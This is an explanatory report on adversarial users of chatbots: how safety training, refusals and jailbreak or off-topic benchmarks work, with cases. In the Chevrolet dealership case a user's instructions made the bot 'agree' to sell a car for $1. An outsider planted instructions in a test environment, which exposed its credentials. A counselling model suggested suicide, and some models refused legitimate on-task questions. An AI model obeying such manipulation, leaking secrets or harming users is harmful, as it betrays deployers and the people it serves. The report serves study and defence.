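# Adversarial users: how people push AI systems outside their intended tasks, and what safety benchmarks miss

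## Language models, safety training and safety benchmarks

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text likely to follow it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Developers train these systems to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. They compare how often systems respond unsafely by running safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring rule.

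Most people want a chatbot to do things like draft a letter or fix a spreadsheet, but an adversarial user deliberately chooses inputs to make the system do what its developer or deployer meant to prevent. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards would otherwise block.

### From continuing text to following instructions

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the long and expensive stage, they feed it text from across the internet, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and set it a single task, which is to predict the next token. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the very many numbers that determine its output, so that the token which did come next gets a higher probability. In symbols, the algorithm makes this quantity small:

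$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gave to $y_t$. The model learns whatever helps it predict that token, including grammar and facts that nobody programmed into it.

The result, a base model, only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add four more questions, because on many web pages one question follows another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes predicting the next token of a web page from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To train GPT-3, a base model, to follow instructions, the team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.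 Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team trained the first model, by trial and error, to produce answers that the second one scored highly.

Contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers have changed the method considerably since 2022, but its first step, instruction fine-tuning, remains standard in many training pipelines, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

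### How a model learns to refuse

Refusals come out of the same machinery. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model to imitate the pairs alongside ordinary requests with ordinary answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training makes small as a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(x_h, y_r) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(x_b, y_a)$$

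The first sum is over harmful requests $x_h$ and their refusals $y_r$, and the second is over harmless requests $x_b$ and their helpful answers $y_a$. The term $\ell$ is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the refusals get.

Models can learn to refuse from few examples and in few training steps. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing experiments from 2023, reports that when refusals make up about 5% of the training examples, the model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared training on one fixed refusal with training on one fixed reply unrelated to refusing. Models learned both almost perfectly within roughly 100 training steps, and also gave them to harmful prompts outside the training set.

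Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse certain requests, rather than a list of forbidden subjects or code that checks each request and blocks it. The formula does not define harm, and which features of a request trigger a refusal depends partly on accidents of the training examples. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. The fakery makes the request objectionable, but training ties the refusal to the whole sentence, including "Can you help me" and the making of a video. To measure this effect, they cut the harmful part out of their training requests and gave the harmless remainders to a model whose earlier safety training had been removed. The model refused 3.63% of these remainders before the new training and all of them after training on refusals alone. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, it refused 71.37%, and this figure fell to 45.38% as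 the wording moved further from the original.

In another run, the same model refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems, even though its training data included about 22,000 ordinary examples. The models were small and the training runs fairly crude, so this result is not a reason to expect commercial chatbots to refuse arithmetic. But a hand-written rule against fake testimonials would never have caused this mistake. The opposite error matters more here, because a model may not refuse a harmful request in unfamiliar wording, and many jailbreaks depend on that.

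Deployed models usually pick each token partly at random, so a model can also refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses to each request in a set, keeping the wording the same, and measured a 50% success rate using a language model as the judge.

### The parts of a deployed system

A language model is one component of the system a person uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model GPT-5 from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The model's developer and the system's deployer can also be different companies, as when a shop runs its customer service chatbot on a model it rents.

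A chatbot's input normally begins with a system prompt, in which the deployer sets out the chatbot's role and limits (for example, to answer only questions about train tickets). The user's messages and the model's earlier replies follow. Markers separate these parts, but the model receives them all as one sequence of tokens. It gives the system prompt priority only as far as it has been trained to, so the deployer's limits, like trained refusals, are not mechanically enforced.

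Classifiers are separate models that label an input or output as allowed or not, and the system can block a message based on that label, whatever the main model has produced. Classifiers also learn from examples, and some attacks get past them. Many systems also give the model tools, such as a web browser, a memory or control of a computer, so a harmful output can be an action as well as text. Developers can monitor accounts for misuse and restrict access. A guard mechanism is anything that keeps a system from producing harmful or off-task output, and the term covers all of these protections, from safety training to access rules.

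### Distributions and samples

A probability distribution over inputs gives the relative frequency of every input a system might receive. Nobody can list every input to a chatbot, but similar inputs can be grouped. Contractors working for Ouyang and colleagues sorted prompts from OpenAI's customers and found that 45.6% asked the model to generate text, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% were brainstorming and 4.2% asked for a summary. The rest fell into several other groups.

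How often a system fails depends on this mix as well as on the system. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs of kind $i$, and $r_i$ is how often the system responds unsafely to that kind, the overall rate is

$$R = \sum_i p_i \, r_i$$

Suppose a system responds unsafely to 0.1% of ordinary requests and to 20% of carefully disguised ones. If disguised requests make up 1% of the traffic, the overall rate of unsafe responses is $R = 0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.2$, or about 0.3%. For a person who sends only disguised requests, $R$ is 20%, about 67 times as high, even though the system is the same.

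Testers cannot try every input, so they take a sample. If the sample is random, they can calculate a margin of error. For example, 20 unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts put the rate at 2%, plus or minus about 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin covers only chance variation in sampling from one distribution, so it does not apply if the inputs after release come from a different one. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a score as an estimate and ask testers to specify what it estimates, including the distribution of attack goals and the conditions under which the attacker works.

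A model can also behave differently on inputs that are unlike its training examples. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, which did not resemble what customers wanted, and tested them on real customer prompts. Contractors preferred these versions to a baseline trained only on written demonstrations less than 30% of the time. They preferred the version trained on human feedback to the same baseline 73.4% of the time.

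Behaviour learned in training carries over to some extent. The model trained on feedback could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though both were very rare in its training data. Safe behaviour seems to carry over less reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites findings that chatbots act harmfully more often in languages that made up little of the text they learned from.

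### How a benchmark arrives at a score

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has a general safety benchmark called AILuminate. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) built a jailbreak test on top of it.

To choose prompts, they first ran about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts through 12 systems and kept those to which at least two systems had responded unsafely, favouring the ones that most systems had handled well. Two reviewers then picked 24 for each of 11 hazard categories, 264 in all. This is a sensible way to find prompts on which an attack can make a visible difference. But the paper acknowledges that they are not a random sample, so the resulting percentages don't show how often a chatbot responds unsafely in everyday use.

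Each system then responded to each prompt in a fresh conversation, with the same settings for the plain and attacked versions. The eight systems in this run were open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Maple and colleagues expect systems with added guardrails to resist attacks better than models without them.

A judge then labels every response safe or unsafe. The judge can be a person, a search for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", or a language model working from a rubric. MLCommons uses a group of language models. They give each response two ratings from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives usable help. In nine of the 11 categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. The choice of judge can change the score greatly. Nguyen and colleagues scored one family of attacks at 96.0% with a phrase search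 and at 2.7% with a model judge.

The unsafe-response rate is the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of responses judged. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. Suppose testers give a system 200 harmful requests in plain words and the judge marks 10 responses unsafe. The unsafe-response rate is 5%. They then rewrite each request using each of three known jailbreaks, and 90 of the 600 attempts succeed. The attack success rate is 15%.

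$$\text{unsafe-response rate} = \frac{10}{200} = 5\% \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{90}{600} = 15\%$$

Maple and colleagues call this difference of 10 percentage points the Resilience Gap. In their own run, the average rate rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points.

The 15% in the example is a rate per attempt. Someone willing to try all three jailbreaks cares about the share of requests on which at least one works, and the attack success rate alone doesn't determine that share. The 90 successes might fall on 90 different requests, which is 45% of the 200, or all three jailbreaks might work on the same 30 requests and fail on the rest, which is 15%.

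The decimals can also make the results look more precise than they are. The MLCommons rate for plain requests about violent crime was 1.56%, which works out to three of the 192 responses that eight systems gave to 24 prompts.

Some benchmarks convert the rate of unsafe responses into a grade. MLCommons divides a system's rate by that of a fixed reference system. A system earns "Very Good" if its rate is at most half the reference rate, and "Poor" if it is at least three times the reference rate. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold, of at most 0.1% unsafe responses. A "Very Good" system is therefore much safer than the reference system, but may not be safe enough for a given use.

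### The word "jailbreak"

The word "jailbreak" is older than chatbots. It may come from Unix-like operating systems, where an administrator can confine a program to one part of the file system, called a "jail", and where people used tools to break out. iPhone owners gave the word its modern sense when they removed Apple's restrictions so they could run whatever software they chose. Owners of game consoles did much the same, and in 2011 Sony sued George Hotz for jailbreaking the PlayStation 3.

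OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By February 2023, news reports were using "jailbreak" for prompts that got the chatbot to ignore its restrictions, and researchers soon began using the term too.

The metaphor of jailbreaking fits phones better than chatbots. Jailbreaking a phone changes its software until an update undoes the change. Jailbreaking a chatbot usually leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next user gets the same model. The user just writes text that gets the model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

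Conventional safety benchmarks do not include adversarial users. AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts per language, written to test how a system handles ordinary, sensitive or openly harmful requests. Maple and colleagues warn that a strong result on AILuminate does not establish that a system will stay safe when people deliberately try to get around its safeguards. They treat safe handling of the benchmark's requests and resistance to deliberate attacks as related but separate properties.

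## The intended task distribution and how a system leaves it

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about branch opening hours, stock, product leaflets and ordering repeat prescriptions. The chain rents the model from a developer and uses a system prompt to limit it to these subjects. The chain also uses the prompt to forbid the assistant from advising people on their own treatment, because that is the pharmacist's job.

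The assistant's intended task distribution is the range of inputs the chain built it to handle, together with their relative frequencies. The frequencies matter because a mistake about opening hours may reach thousands of customers, while one about a rarely sold ointment may reach only a few. Companies rarely write this distribution down. They write a system prompt and some documentation, perhaps collect a few hundred sample conversations, and leave testers to infer the rest.

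The edge of the range is vague too. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026), a paper on defending chatbots against planted instructions, sorts off-task requests into four levels by how far they are from the system prompt's domain and topic. For the pharmacy, the nearest level might include asking which of two creams is better for a rash, and the farthest might include asking the assistant to debug a program. Requests at the nearest level look reasonable, and two employees of the chain could easily disagree about whether the assistant should answer them.

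### Three regions

People call an input "out-of-distribution" when it is unlike the inputs the system was designed for, trained on or tested on. Those can be three quite different sets, and they are easy to confuse.

The pharmacy chain decides what the assistant should do. The developer decides what safety training and tests cover, usually long before the chain becomes a customer and without a pharmacy in mind. Pre-training mostly determines what the model can do, which is far more than the chain wants from it or the safety work covers. A system prompt about pharmacies doesn't remove the model's ability to write a sonnet or explain tax law.

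The danger lies in what the model can do but safety training did not cover. Let $C$ be the inputs that the model can answer competently, $S$ the inputs that safety training covered, and $H$ the inputs to which a competent answer would be harmful. The dangerous inputs are those in both $C$ and $H$ but not in $S$:

$$(C \cap H) \setminus S$$

The intended task does not appear in this expression because a request can be far outside it and still be harmless or well covered by safety training. An input outside $C$ poses no danger of this kind, because the model can't give a useful answer to it. Each gain in ability therefore adds to what safety training has to cover. For example, users can't misuse a model in a language it can't read, but its successor may read that language well.

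In reality, $S$ has no sharp boundary. Refusals carry over to some requests that differ from the training examples but not to others, a gap researchers call mismatched generalization.

### Four inputs to the pharmacy assistant

A customer might ask the assistant for help with a wedding speech. Another might ask directly how to alter a prescription to get more of a strong painkiller. A more careful user might pursue the same goal in a form that harmful requests seldom take in training data, such as a rarely used language. A fourth might ask a series of questions about a leaflet, each of which the assistant is allowed to answer, until the answers add up to a dosing plan for that user.

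| Input | Unlike what the chain designed for? | Unlike what safety training covered? | Unlike what testers tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding speech | Yes | No, but training taught the model to help | Usually, because harm benchmarks leave it out |
| Plain request to alter a prescription | Yes | No | No |
| Same purpose in an unusual form | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the test set has only plain wording |
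| Run of permitted questions | Only as a whole | Only as a whole | Yes, if every test prompt starts a fresh conversation |

The plain request about the painkiller is far from what the chain built the assistant to do, but safety training covers such requests, so the model will probably refuse it. Only the chain's system prompt gives the model a reason to decline the wedding speech.

A stray wedding speech does the chain very little harm, but off-topic help can do more in a regulated business. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats out-of-scope advice as a separate concern. In its example, a user asks an assistant on a clinical research platform for a diagnosis, though the assistant should only answer questions about the software. Even a technically correct answer could breach regulations or professional norms.

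The run of leaflet questions is harder to classify, because no single message in it is out-of-distribution in any sense. *Intended Use Evasion*, a test from the AI evaluation software company LatticeFlow, illustrates the same problem with a legal research assistant. The assistant declines to give advice, then summarises cases, and a few requests later has turned the summaries into recommended steps for someone in the user's position. The judge in this test therefore reads the whole conversation. The MLCommons jailbreak test starts a new conversation for each prompt, so it cannot include this kind of gradual build-up.

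### Drift and search

Inputs also move away from the intended distribution through natural drift, when nobody is trying to make the system fail. The pharmacy's customers ask about flu in winter, a new medicine brings questions no one foresaw, and the chain may open branches where people write in another language. An adversarial user moves away from the distribution deliberately, searching for inputs on which the system fails.

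Drift and adversarial search can lead to the same input. A customer who writes in a language that is rare in the training data may get an answer that the assistant should have withheld, and an adversarial user may choose the language for that reason. Under drift, inputs arrive for reasons that have little to do with the system's weaknesses, whereas an adversarial user drops whatever the system refuses and keeps whatever works, so the inputs concentrate where the system fails.

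If drift replaces 5% of the pharmacy's traffic with new inputs, the overall failure rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points, even if the assistant fails on all of them. The chain can sample recent conversations, see what has changed and adjust the system. The same limit holds if adversarial users send the 5%, but unlike drift from the flu season, their inputs can change in response to the chain's adjustments, because they can look for another wording when the chain blocks one.

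Systems can also fail to recognise that an innocent request falls outside their task. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), researchers put 10 undisguised out-of-scope questions to a drug-design agent, a system in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. One question asked for a metal-organic framework, a porous crystalline material. The agent seldom recognised that such questions were out of scope, though ten is a small sample. In a different kind of failure, an agent exceeds its scope without any user pushing it, for example by taking actions nobody asked for during an ordinary task.

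### Average loss and maximum loss

Ordinary use and deliberate search call for different measurements. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss on input $x$, a number that is 0 for an acceptable response and larger for a worse one. The average-case measure is the expected loss over the intended task distribution $D$, where $D(x)$ is the share of inputs that are $x$:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\ell(x)] = \sum_x D(x)\,\ell(x)$$

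The worst-case measure is the largest loss on any input that an attacker can reach:

$$R_{\text{max}}(B) = \max_{x \in A(B)} \ell(x)$$

Here $A(B)$ is the set of inputs that an attacker with budget $B$ can send. The budget can be money, time, skill or a number of attempts, and it depends on the type of attacker. If the attacker can also send every ordinary input, the maximum is at least as large as the average, so a low maximum guarantees a low average.

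The reverse does not hold. No term in the sum for $R_{\text{avg}}$ can be larger than the total, so $D(x)\,\ell(x) \le R_{\text{avg}}$. For any input that occurs at all, this gives

$$\ell(x) \le \frac{R_{\text{avg}}}{D(x)}$$

This guarantee is useful for common inputs. If the average loss is 0.001 and an input makes up a tenth of the traffic, the loss on that input is at most 0.01. If the input makes up a millionth of the traffic, the limit is 1,000, which is useless if the loss can never exceed 1. If the input is outside the intended task distribution, $D(x)$ is zero and the average contains no information about the loss on it.

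More testing of the same kind barely helps to find failures triggered by rare inputs. Suppose the chain's testers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no failures. They can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. But if a particular wording appears once in ten million conversations, their sample had only about a 0.1% chance of including it.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made this point about image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. A classifier with low expected loss can still do arbitrarily badly on a given picture. They used a version of the maximum in which the attacker starts from an ordinary input and changes it slightly. In simplified notation it is

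$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(x')\Big]$$

where $N_\epsilon(x)$ contains the inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, so that $\epsilon$ acts as the budget. With a budget of zero the attacker can change nothing, and the quantity falls back to the ordinary expected loss, as *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) notes.

Any attack that testers run gives only a lower bound on the maximum damage, because a better attack might have done more. In 2018 that bound could be very far off. One defence had kept a classifier's accuracy at 75% in its original evaluation, but Uesato and colleagues reduced it to 0% with a stronger search. They reduced accuracy under another defence from 75% to below 10%.

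Researchers can estimate risk better if they list everything the attacker may do. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the risk from a specified set of attacker actions. Users of the method choose the probability that an unlucky training set makes the limits wrong, often about one in a million. Nobody has such a list for a chatbot, since an attacker can type anything.

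With a large enough budget $B$, the maximum $R_{\text{max}}(B)$ is probably close to the worst possible value for most chatbots, so it can't distinguish a system that fails at the first clumsy attempt from one that resists experts for weeks. Comparing them requires knowing how $R_{\text{max}}(B)$ rises as the budget grows.

### The car dealer's chatbot

In an early case from December 2023, users led a company chatbot off its intended task. Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, had a website assistant that ran on ChatGPT and came from Fullpath, which sells marketing and sales software to car dealers. According to The Autopian, a car website, a user named Chris White appears to have been the first to discover that the assistant would go off task. Screen captures soon showed it answering questions about Python programming.

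Another user, Chris Bakke, told the assistant to end every response by calling it a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. VentureBeat reported that he then got it to accept $1 for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe, which normally starts at $58,195. The offer was not binding, according to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, and Fullpath shut the assistant down on the dealership's site.

Fullpath learned of the trouble from an automated alert about unusual traffic, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). The Autopian reported more than 3,000 attempts that weekend. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said that most people who tried could not get the assistant off its script. He may well have been right, but this did not protect the company, because one successful attempt was enough to make the news.

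The evidence for the case is mostly screenshots. The Autopian tried the chatbots about a day after the first reports. By then they were refusing questions unrelated to cars, and the site could not confirm that they had ever been as open as users claimed.

Safety training doesn't generally teach a model to refuse requests for programming help or a cheap car. The dealership relied on instructions to the model, and a user's instructions overrode them. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) advises deployers not to assume that a policy in a system prompt will hold against a determined adversary, and to put fixed checks outside the model before any action with consequences. Such checks can easily enforce a minimum price, but a ban on personal medical advice is much harder to enforce this way.

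### How often models leave a narrow task

The dealer's chatbot is one anecdote about an old system, but Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, measured the same weakness in 20 open-weight models and six closed ones. They turned each model into 21 narrow assistants, using a different system prompt for each. One of them, MediScheduler, books medical appointments and must not give medical advice, so it closely resembles the pharmacy assistant. The prompts set out the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, a standard reply to off-topic requests and rules for resisting manipulation.

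Each assistant received 50 questions within its task, written by ChatGPT-5 and checked by three people. It also received 3,351 off-topic questions from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as astronomy and law. A language model then rewrote every off-topic question to look like part of the assistant's work while keeping its content. In the paper's example, MediScheduler declines to convert a mixed number into a fraction but does so when the request is presented as part of a compliance audit. The correct answer stayed the same in about 99% of the multiple-choice rewrites the team checked.

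Lei and colleagues call the rewritten questions "adaptive". The rewriting takes into account the assistant's policies but not the model's answers, so most security researchers would call this a static attack, meaning one fixed in advance. A user who revised each attempt after seeing the last reply could do more.

These are the rates for some of the models in English, in per cent:

| Model | Accepted on-task questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
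|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

Disguising the questions barely changed how often Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 refused them, but it cut GPT-5's refusals by about a third and nearly eliminated Llama-3.3's. Of the 12 open-weight models in the main comparison, only Mistral (24B) refused more than half of the disguised questions, and it also refused more than a quarter of the questions within its intended task. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the opposite pattern, answering most of the plain questions and refusing most of the disguised ones. Perhaps a plain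 exam question resembles an ordinary request for help, and the rewriting makes it look suspicious. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

The benchmark's overall score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate $AR$ and the refusal rate $RR$, where $RR$ is the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised questions:

$$OS = \frac{2 \times AR \times RR}{AR + RR}$$

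GPT-5 gets 89.0% on this score although it answered more than a third of the disguised questions, so the separate columns are more informative. Those columns are still averages over one set of disguises. Lei and colleagues used a further rewrite to get GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a coding question that the system prompt prohibited.

One failure also made the next more likely. The team gave a human resources assistant a disguised question that its model had previously answered, then repeated the tests in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusals fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Gemma-3 (27B) still refused nearly all the plain questions, but its refusals of disguised ones fell from 74.2% to 23.3%. How a model treats an input therefore depends on what came earlier in the conversation, which is a problem for a pharmacy whose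 assistant takes questions one after another.

A longer system prompt helped up to a point. Llama-3.3 refused 18.4% of plain off-topic questions with only the first of the prompt's eight paragraphs, 84.6% with six and 70.7% with all eight. It refused no more than 5% of disguised ones at any prompt length. Adding a reminder of the system prompt after the user's message worked much better for Llama-3.3, raising its refusals of disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%. But the same reminder made Gemma-3 (27B) reject most of its legitimate questions, cutting acceptance from 73.7% to 37.1%. In one case, a short course of extra training on 2,000 examples of questions to accept or refuse did harm, reducing a small Qwen model's refusals of plain off-topic questions from 59.6% to 2.9%.

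Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and they treat this as a sign that its other safeguards may fail too. This inference seems hasty, because the ban on fractions comes only from the system prompt, whereas the refusal to help forge a prescription also comes from safety training, and a model can easily fail at one and not the other. The exam questions are good evidence of how well an assistant keeps to a deployer's limits, but weak evidence of how easily someone could get dangerous help from it.

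### Models with no single task

The pharmacy's assistant has a describable task, but the general-purpose model underneath it does not. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this makes the security of language models harder even to define. For image classifiers, researchers could agree that a wrong label was a failure and that the attacker could change each pixel by at most, say, 8 steps on a scale of 255. For chatbots, deciding what counts as harmful is partly a matter of judgement, and there is no agreed limit on what the attacker may write. A request in an invented language is odd, but people do ask chatbots to play with invented languages, so it is hard to say that the developer never intended it.

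Listing forbidden outputs instead of defining the intended inputs is difficult because people can express the same knowledge in many ways and can split a harmful request into innocent questions. Rando and colleagues make this point in response to the view that jailbreaks might be a simpler problem than the older ones, since a model should never give instructions for explosives, whatever the context, while a classifier must give each label to the right inputs. The pharmacy has the same difficulty with its leaflet, because every line is public and only the finished dosing plan is off limits.

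Another option is to use actual traffic as the distribution, much as Ouyang and colleagues did when they sorted their customers' prompts by type. This gives real frequencies, but they reflect what people do with the system, including what adversarial users already do, so they don't show what the developer intended.

Researchers can also set an artificial limit on attacks, for instance by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues favour such well-defined problems for scientific work because researchers can at least measure progress on them. But real attackers won't respect the limit, and some researchers see the move away from such toy problems as a sign that the field has finally started working on the real problem.

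In the same paper, newer models were harder to attack than their predecessors, but most could still produce harmful output under attack, so the improvement was mainly in the average case rather than the worst case.

The objection about undefined tasks is correct in that "outside the intended task" means little for a general-purpose chatbot. But we can still meaningfully describe an input as unlike what safety training covered or what testers tried, because developers know which examples they used. The dangerous region $(C \cap H) \setminus S$ doesn't depend on the intended task either, though $H$ remains vague because people disagree about which answers are harmful.

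### Intended purpose in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has a similar concept, "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. An intended purpose gives the range of tasks in an intended task distribution but not their frequencies, and it is practical because a regulator can look it up.

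"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The definition has no exception for deliberate misuse. People have been tricking company chatbots in public since at least 2023, so the pharmacy chain could hardly claim that it did not expect anyone to try. It is much harder to say whether the chain should have foreseen one particular strange wording, and the definition does not settle this.

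Other definitions on the same page mainly concern typical use. "Performance" is a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and "testing in real-world conditions" is testing for that purpose. A company could do well on both without ever encountering an adversarial user.

The Act defines general-purpose models by ability rather than by purpose, as models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", which is close to the region $C$. Purpose matters again when someone puts such a system to a particular use. CEE Legal Matters describes a hypothetical company whose staff screen CVs with Microsoft's Copilot although Microsoft's terms forbid it. That could change the system's intended purpose and make the company, perhaps without its knowledge, the provider of a high-risk system, with the legal duties that follow. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026. According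 to the Council of the EU (2026), an amendment delays them to December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

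## Who adversarial users are

An adversarial user is someone who deliberately chooses their input to get an AI system to do something its operator meant to prevent. A customer who asks a pharmacy chain's assistant for a wedding speech, unaware that the chain forbids it, is not an adversarial user. They become one if the assistant refuses and they then disguise the request as a question about a leaflet.

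Adversarial use doesn't require malice, since the wedding speech harms nobody. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people about attacking language models for *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. One gave a similar definition: getting a model to do something its creators did not want.

*Don't Listen To Me* (Inie et al., 2024) describes a user study with 92 participants of varied expertise. People with no training in computing or language models managed to jailbreak chatbots, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking highly tended to succeed more often.

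### Accidents, planted instructions and authorised tests

Some people run into serious failures without looking for them. One interviewee described ordinary problems to a counselling model he was trying out, and it suggested that he kill himself, which is worse than what many jailbreaks produce. Inie and colleagues therefore separate harmful output that the user seeks from harmful output that the user doesn't, and also ask whether the output affects the user or somebody else. If a person goads a chatbot for twenty turns until it is rude to them in private, the harm is slight, but if the twentieth reply reveals confidential data, the effort it took does little to reduce the harm.

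In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the system reads, such as a web page or a document. The user may know nothing about it and may be the victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, describes one case. A Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, planted instructions in the automated test environment of a company that sells AI services. The environment then exposed the credentials it held to the criminal, including keys to several developers' models. The criminal was also using Claude to run the attacks, so the same person can be an adversarial user of one system and an outsider to another.

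Red teamers use the same methods as adversarial users but have the developer's permission, which isn't visible in their prompts. Inie and colleagues use the term more broadly, for all their interviewees, including people who attacked models in their spare time without authorisation.

### Kinds of adversarial user

Adversarial users differ in their goals, skill, access and budget. The table gives rough tendencies, and one person can fit several rows.

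| Kind | Usual goal | Skill | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The curious | To see what happens | None needed | Public chatbot | Minutes |
| Hobbyists | Fun, attention, shared discoveries | Learnt from one another | Public chatbot | Hours or evenings |
| Researchers and bounty hunters | To find flaws and report them | Usually high | Public models or a testing programme | Weeks, sometimes for a reward |
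| Customers seeking an advantage | A bargain, or the model's abilities for a rival product | Low to high | A company's chatbot or paid accounts | Minutes to a company's budget |
| Criminals and hacktivists | Money or a political cause | Low to high | Paid or stolen accounts | Sometimes the victim's money |
| State-linked groups | Intelligence or influence | Often high | Many accounts | Large |
| Automated attackers | Whatever their operator wants | Partly in the software | Direct connection to a model | Thousands of requests |

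### Why hobbyists do it

Inie and colleagues held their interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each one to suggest others. Participants' employers included Microsoft, Google and a cannabis farm. The team recorded almost 27 hours of video, tagged the transcripts and grouped the tags to develop a theory of what people were doing and why.

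Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described a trance of trial and error that could last an hour or two. Another challenged friends and family to get a chatbot to suggest crimes. Many also worried about harm, and one wanted the public to see that the systems fail against a clever opponent. Others had professional reasons, such as a job on a company's red team or the hope of getting one. Many enjoyed the attention their posts brought. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. None claimed to be an adversarial user all the time, and they also used the models for ordinary tasks such as perfecting a recipe for sweet potato fries.

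The paper's description of the activity as non-malicious largely reflects how the team chose its subjects. They recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. They avoid giving counts for most findings because the method is meant to discover motives, not measure how common they are. The interviews are good evidence that many people jailbreak chatbots for harmless reasons, but they are not a reliable way to estimate the proportion who do.

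*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports more recent interviews, with people who study red teaming. Some took it up after seeing users get round safeguards and post the conversations online. Others wanted to fill technical gaps or were responding to their organisations. These people are closer to researchers than to hobbyists, so their answers don't show whether the hobbyists' motives have changed.

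### Jailbreak prompts posted online

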